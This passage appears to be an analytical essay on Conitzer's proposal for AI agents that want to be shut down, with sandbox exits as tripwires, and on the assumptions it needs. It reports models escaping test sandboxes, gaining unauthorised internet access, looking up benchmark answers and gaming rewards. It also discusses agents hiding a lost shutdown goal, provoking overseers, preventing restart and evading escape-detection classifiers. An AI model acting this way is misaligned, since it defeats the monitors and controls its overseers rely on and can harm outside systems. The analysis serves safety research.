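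For example, suppose only hacking and persuasion matter, and each has a score from 0 to 10. A model that scores 7 for hacking and 5 for persuasion, or (7,5), is dangerous. A model can get past the barrier if it scores at least 5 for hacking and at least 3 for persuasion. A developer who tests a model at (6,4) sees it shut itself down, and never builds the one at (7,5). But a developer who moves from (4,3) to (8,6) gets no warning, because the first model is too weak to get past the barrier and the second is already dangerous.

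A model at (2,8) may be dangerous because of its persuasion alone, but it hacks too poorly to use this exit. It needs another exit, such as one at (0,6), which any model with a persuasion score of at least 6 can use.

| Model (hacking, persuasion) | Dangerous | Can use the exit at (5,3) | Can use the exit at (0,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3) | No | No | No |
| (6,4) | No | Yes | No |
| (7,5) | Yes | Yes | No |
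| (8,6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (2,8) | Yes | No | Yes |

### Whether every danger opens an exit first

To satisfy (a), developers have to think of every dangerous ability in advance and put an exit below each one. A model in the example could have a harmless-looking score of (4,2) and still be good at designing viruses, which neither number measures. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus. A model could help someone do this for a bad purpose by answering questions through the channel its developers had given it, without having to break out of anything.

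Developers could add an exit for this ability too, such as a set of biology problems that open the inner sandbox when solved. The problems would have to be easier than the dangerous work, so developers would need to know roughly what that work involves.

An agent can also manipulate people through the channel it is permitted to use. The shutdown website would shut down such an agent only if the agent could persuade someone to visit it, which may take a different skill. An agent might gradually bias the advice it gives to a manager who trusts it, yet fail to talk anyone into opening a strange web address. Training staff never to open such addresses would make it harder for the agent to get itself shut down, without making the manager any harder to mislead.

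Developers cannot safely infer one ability from another either. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 nevertheless escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. This counts in favour of Conitzer's approach, because a low hacking score does not show that a model can't get out, while a real exit tests that directly.

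### Whether developers would get a warning in time

Abilities can rise a lot between releases. Constantin reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, and a version trained without Moonshot's cuts to hacking-related material solved 90.5%. K3 came out on 16 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and K3.1 Pro followed about 14 weeks later. If Moonshot had set 50% as the score at which an agent could shut itself down and considered 80% dangerous, neither release would have scored between the two.

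Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's size to decide when to test it again.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because assumption (b) concerns the systems that developers try, and they can try many that they never release. Developers often save intermediate versions of a model during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. A developer with saved versions only days apart could put each one in the sandbox and would probably find one that could exit but was not yet dangerous. But (b) also requires the developer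 to finish each evaluation before going further, so the developer would have to pause training during each one.

A model can also become more capable after training ends. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A developer may test a model without such tools and find that it can't escape, but a customer may later give it those tools.

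Missing the warning does not necessarily mean disaster, because the model at (8,6) can use both exits and may still turn itself off. But the theorem no longer offers protection, so the outcome depends on what an already dangerous system chooses. It may be able to break out of the outer sandbox as well, or prevent anyone from restarting it.

### Whether the agent would take the exit

Current models that get past a restriction tend to carry on with their task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, and in two of them Claude got round a limit on what it could reach. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. K3 also used its freedom to improve its score. None of these models had a goal of being off, so their behaviour does not test Conitzer's design, but it shows the tendency that a shutdown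 goal would have to override when an agent gets past a restriction.

The design might have helped in the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic suspects "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real. A shutdown-seeking agent in the same position could try the shutdown website. The agent would lose nothing if the internet was simulated, and would be shut down before it attacked anyone if the internet was real.

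That works only if the agent still wants to be off. Conitzer worries that a capable agent might start caring about something else, such as its own survival, learning about the world, or making the world better for AI systems in general. It might also keep the goal but decide that the set-up, including the button, was part of a simulation. It is hard to predict what it would do then.

Ordinary faults in training could have a similar effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulated tests, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Models without this training misbehaved less.

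If developers taught an agent to want shutdown and then trained it for a long time on tasks with faults like these, it might end up wanting high scores more than shutdown. Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 to check them, and flagged more than 10% for faults such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

A tripwire that the agent wants to trigger loses its advantage if the agent loses the shutdown goal, and the agent would then have a reason to hide the change. If it could escape but stayed where it was, it would look exactly like an agent too weak to escape, and its developers might release it.

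An external tripwire does not depend on the agent's goals. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its weakness is that a model has a reason to avoid detection, and Anthropic had to modify the version used in training so that it would not teach models to evade it. The two kinds of tripwire therefore fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use both.

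Anthropic also asks its outside evaluators to have a model try to escape from the sandbox before a test begins, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. This resembles assumption (c), except that the model is told to stop rather than having shutdown as its goal. If evaluators recorded how often models that escaped then stopped, they would have the first direct evidence on the assumption without building a shutdown-seeking agent.

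### What developers can learn from a trip and from silence

If an agent shuts itself down through a particular exit, its developers learn that it had at least the ability needed to open that exit and that the shutdown goal worked at least once. They can't conclude that the agent was already dangerous, because the exits are meant to be usable before an agent becomes dangerous.

Some alarms would be false. An agent might leave its sandbox through a configuration mistake, without any special ability, as the Claude models did when they reached the internet. A single visit to Conitzer's public website opens the sandbox, so a curious stranger or a search engine's crawler could release the agent by accident. Developers could avoid this by giving each agent its own hard-to-guess web address.

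When an agent does not trip, its developers learn less. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model can get out, and that a model able to get out has a 70% chance of doing so and shutting down. If it stays in the sandbox, the chance that it could have got out is:

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

Repeating the test helps only if the 30% failure rate comes from random variation between runs. In that case, ten runs in which the model stays put would reduce the chance that it is capable to about 1 in 680,000. But if 30% of capable models stay put because they never learned the shutdown goal, or have lost it, they will do so in every run, and the chance will remain 7% however many times the test is repeated.

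Developers could try to separate these cases by opening the inner sandbox themselves and checking whether the agent presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it lacks the goal, but one that does may either have the goal or have recognised the test and want to appear safe.

### Whether people would stop

No developer has had to respond to an AI system that turned itself off because it had become too capable. The closest evidence is how companies have behaved when their own tests or policies gave them a reason to stop.

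On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, after strengthening its protections, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the critical level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also deactivated an unnamed model that helped to break into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI still released Astra, which was more capable than another model involved in the break-in.

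OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will stop. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’* (2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but decided against it because of its own safety tests. However, assumption (d) requires developers to stop creating stronger systems, and OpenAI stopped only a release. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

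Anthropic once had a policy much closer to (d). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

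Anthropic paused some work later that year without any such commitment. After the July incidents, it stopped some hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic now wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to slow down together.

These cases suggest that companies will pause to fix a specific problem, and may even abandon a model, but that competition makes them reluctant to stop building stronger ones. A self-shutdown would help in one way, because people would have to decide to restart a system that was already off, instead of having to decide to stop, as they do with an ordinary model.

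In other ways, a self-shutdown might be easier to ignore than the results for GPT-6.1 Astra. Deceiving users is an obvious defect, but a model that turns itself off may have been polite, honest and profitable until then. Its developers could tell themselves that they had just made it too eager to shut down. If the model was already in use, customers would also be asking for it back.

Assumption (d) has to hold for at least every developer able to build something stronger. A company that halts after a trip cannot make its competitors halt. Open-weight models such as K3.1 Pro make this harder, because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded, and anyone with the weights could try to train the shutdown goal away. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require American companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Keeping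 that ability would not settle what a company should do after a model had shut itself down.

### Strengthening the barrier and starting again

Goldstein and Robinson would respond to an early shutdown by building a better barrier. Conitzer is more worried about this step, and argues that the original failsafe was pointless if developers respond by making shutdown harder to reach and turning the system back on. Conitzer accepts that a restart may make sense if they first study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable continuing. Even then, Conitzer expects that repeated restarts would probably end badly, perhaps because of an ability nobody had anticipated.

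In the earlier example, the barrier is at (5,3) and danger begins at (7,5). Suppose a developer raises both of the barrier's numbers by one after each trip. The barrier moves to (6,4) after the first trip and to (7,5) after the second, so two small adjustments remove the margin of safety.

Retraining the agent after it shuts itself down also risks selecting for versions that have lost the shutdown goal. If developers train 100 versions that can all escape the sandbox, and five have lost the goal, the other 95 will turn themselves off and the developers will discard them as useless. The remaining five will look like successes because they stay in the sandbox and do their work, but they are the only ones without a failsafe.

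For an ordinary agent, stronger containment is usually an improvement. Anthropic moved its riskiest hacking tests to better-isolated sandboxes after the July incidents, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations after the October report. Developers using Conitzer's design could strengthen the outer sandbox in the same way, but they would have to avoid strengthening the inner one. That may be difficult for a security team whose normal job is to fix every weakness it finds. To help, a company could set a maximum strength for the inner sandbox before deploying the agent and require approval from someone outside the product team to exceed it.

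### Depending on a system that may switch itself off

If the agent shut itself down late, the shutdown could do damage even if the agent harmed nobody in the process, because by then people might depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Conitzer suggests that they could return to an older and slightly weaker model if the sudden loss had not done too much harm. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had enabled the agent to shut itself down, the older model might now be able to do the same.

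Running many copies of an agent makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 copies each run a hospital's supply system, and each has a 0.01% chance per day of finding a way to shut itself down. If the copies succeed independently, about one shuts down each day, and its hospital can replace it. But if they all depend on the same puzzle and someone publishes the solution, all 10,000 may shut down on the same day. An attacker who learned the solution could cause this deliberately. Conitzer prefers puzzles that an agent solves at once or never. Such puzzles would reduce the isolated shutdowns but not the risk of a mass shutdown.

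Developers could give different copies different ways to shut down, so that a method discovered by one would not work for all of them. They could also keep a replacement ready that has no shutdown goal, but it would take over just after people had learned that AI systems of this kind could get past their barriers. The simplest precaution is to use shutdown-seeking agents only where people can manage without them, which limits how much useful work the agents can do.

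### Whether adding the goal can do harm

Because the theorem requires so much, Conitzer also considers the weaker claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods can help and never makes things less safe. This can be true even if developers miss some dangers. Suppose they forget to build an exit for persuasion and then create a model at (6,8), whose persuasive ability makes it dangerous. By luck, it can still leave through the exit at (5,3), so it shuts down. A model at (2,8) would stay inside, but it would also have done so without the shutdown goal.

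The first half of the claim is convincing, since giving agents even some ways to shut themselves down would stop some dangerous ones. The second half is much less convincing. The goal changes how an agent behaves when it can't shut itself down, which is a more serious problem than losing an AI that happened to be good for people. The agent might provoke its overseers into shutting it down, or try to prevent anyone from ever restarting it. An agent without the goal would have no such reason to do either.

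Whether the goal is worth adding therefore depends on how these risks compare. Let d be the chance that the other safety methods fail and leave a dangerous agent, f the chance that the shutdown goal stops such an agent, and h the chance that the goal causes a disaster with an agent that would otherwise have been safe. Adding the goal reduces the overall risk if:

d × f > (1 − d) × h

If d is 5% and f is 50%, the goal helps as long as h is below about 2.6%. If the other methods are ten times better and d is 0.5%, h has to be below about 0.25%. The better the other methods are, the harder it is to justify adding the goal. Nobody has measured f or h, and both depend heavily on the design. A fast, reliable switch would raise f. Using the agent only in closed tests would lower h, because the agent would have fewer people to provoke and less power to do harm.

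The calculation also assumes that developers would be just as careful with the failsafe as without it. With f at 50%, the goal at best halves the risk from a dangerous agent. If developers took more chances because they trusted the failsafe, and this raised d from 5% to more than 10%, people would be less safe than without the goal.
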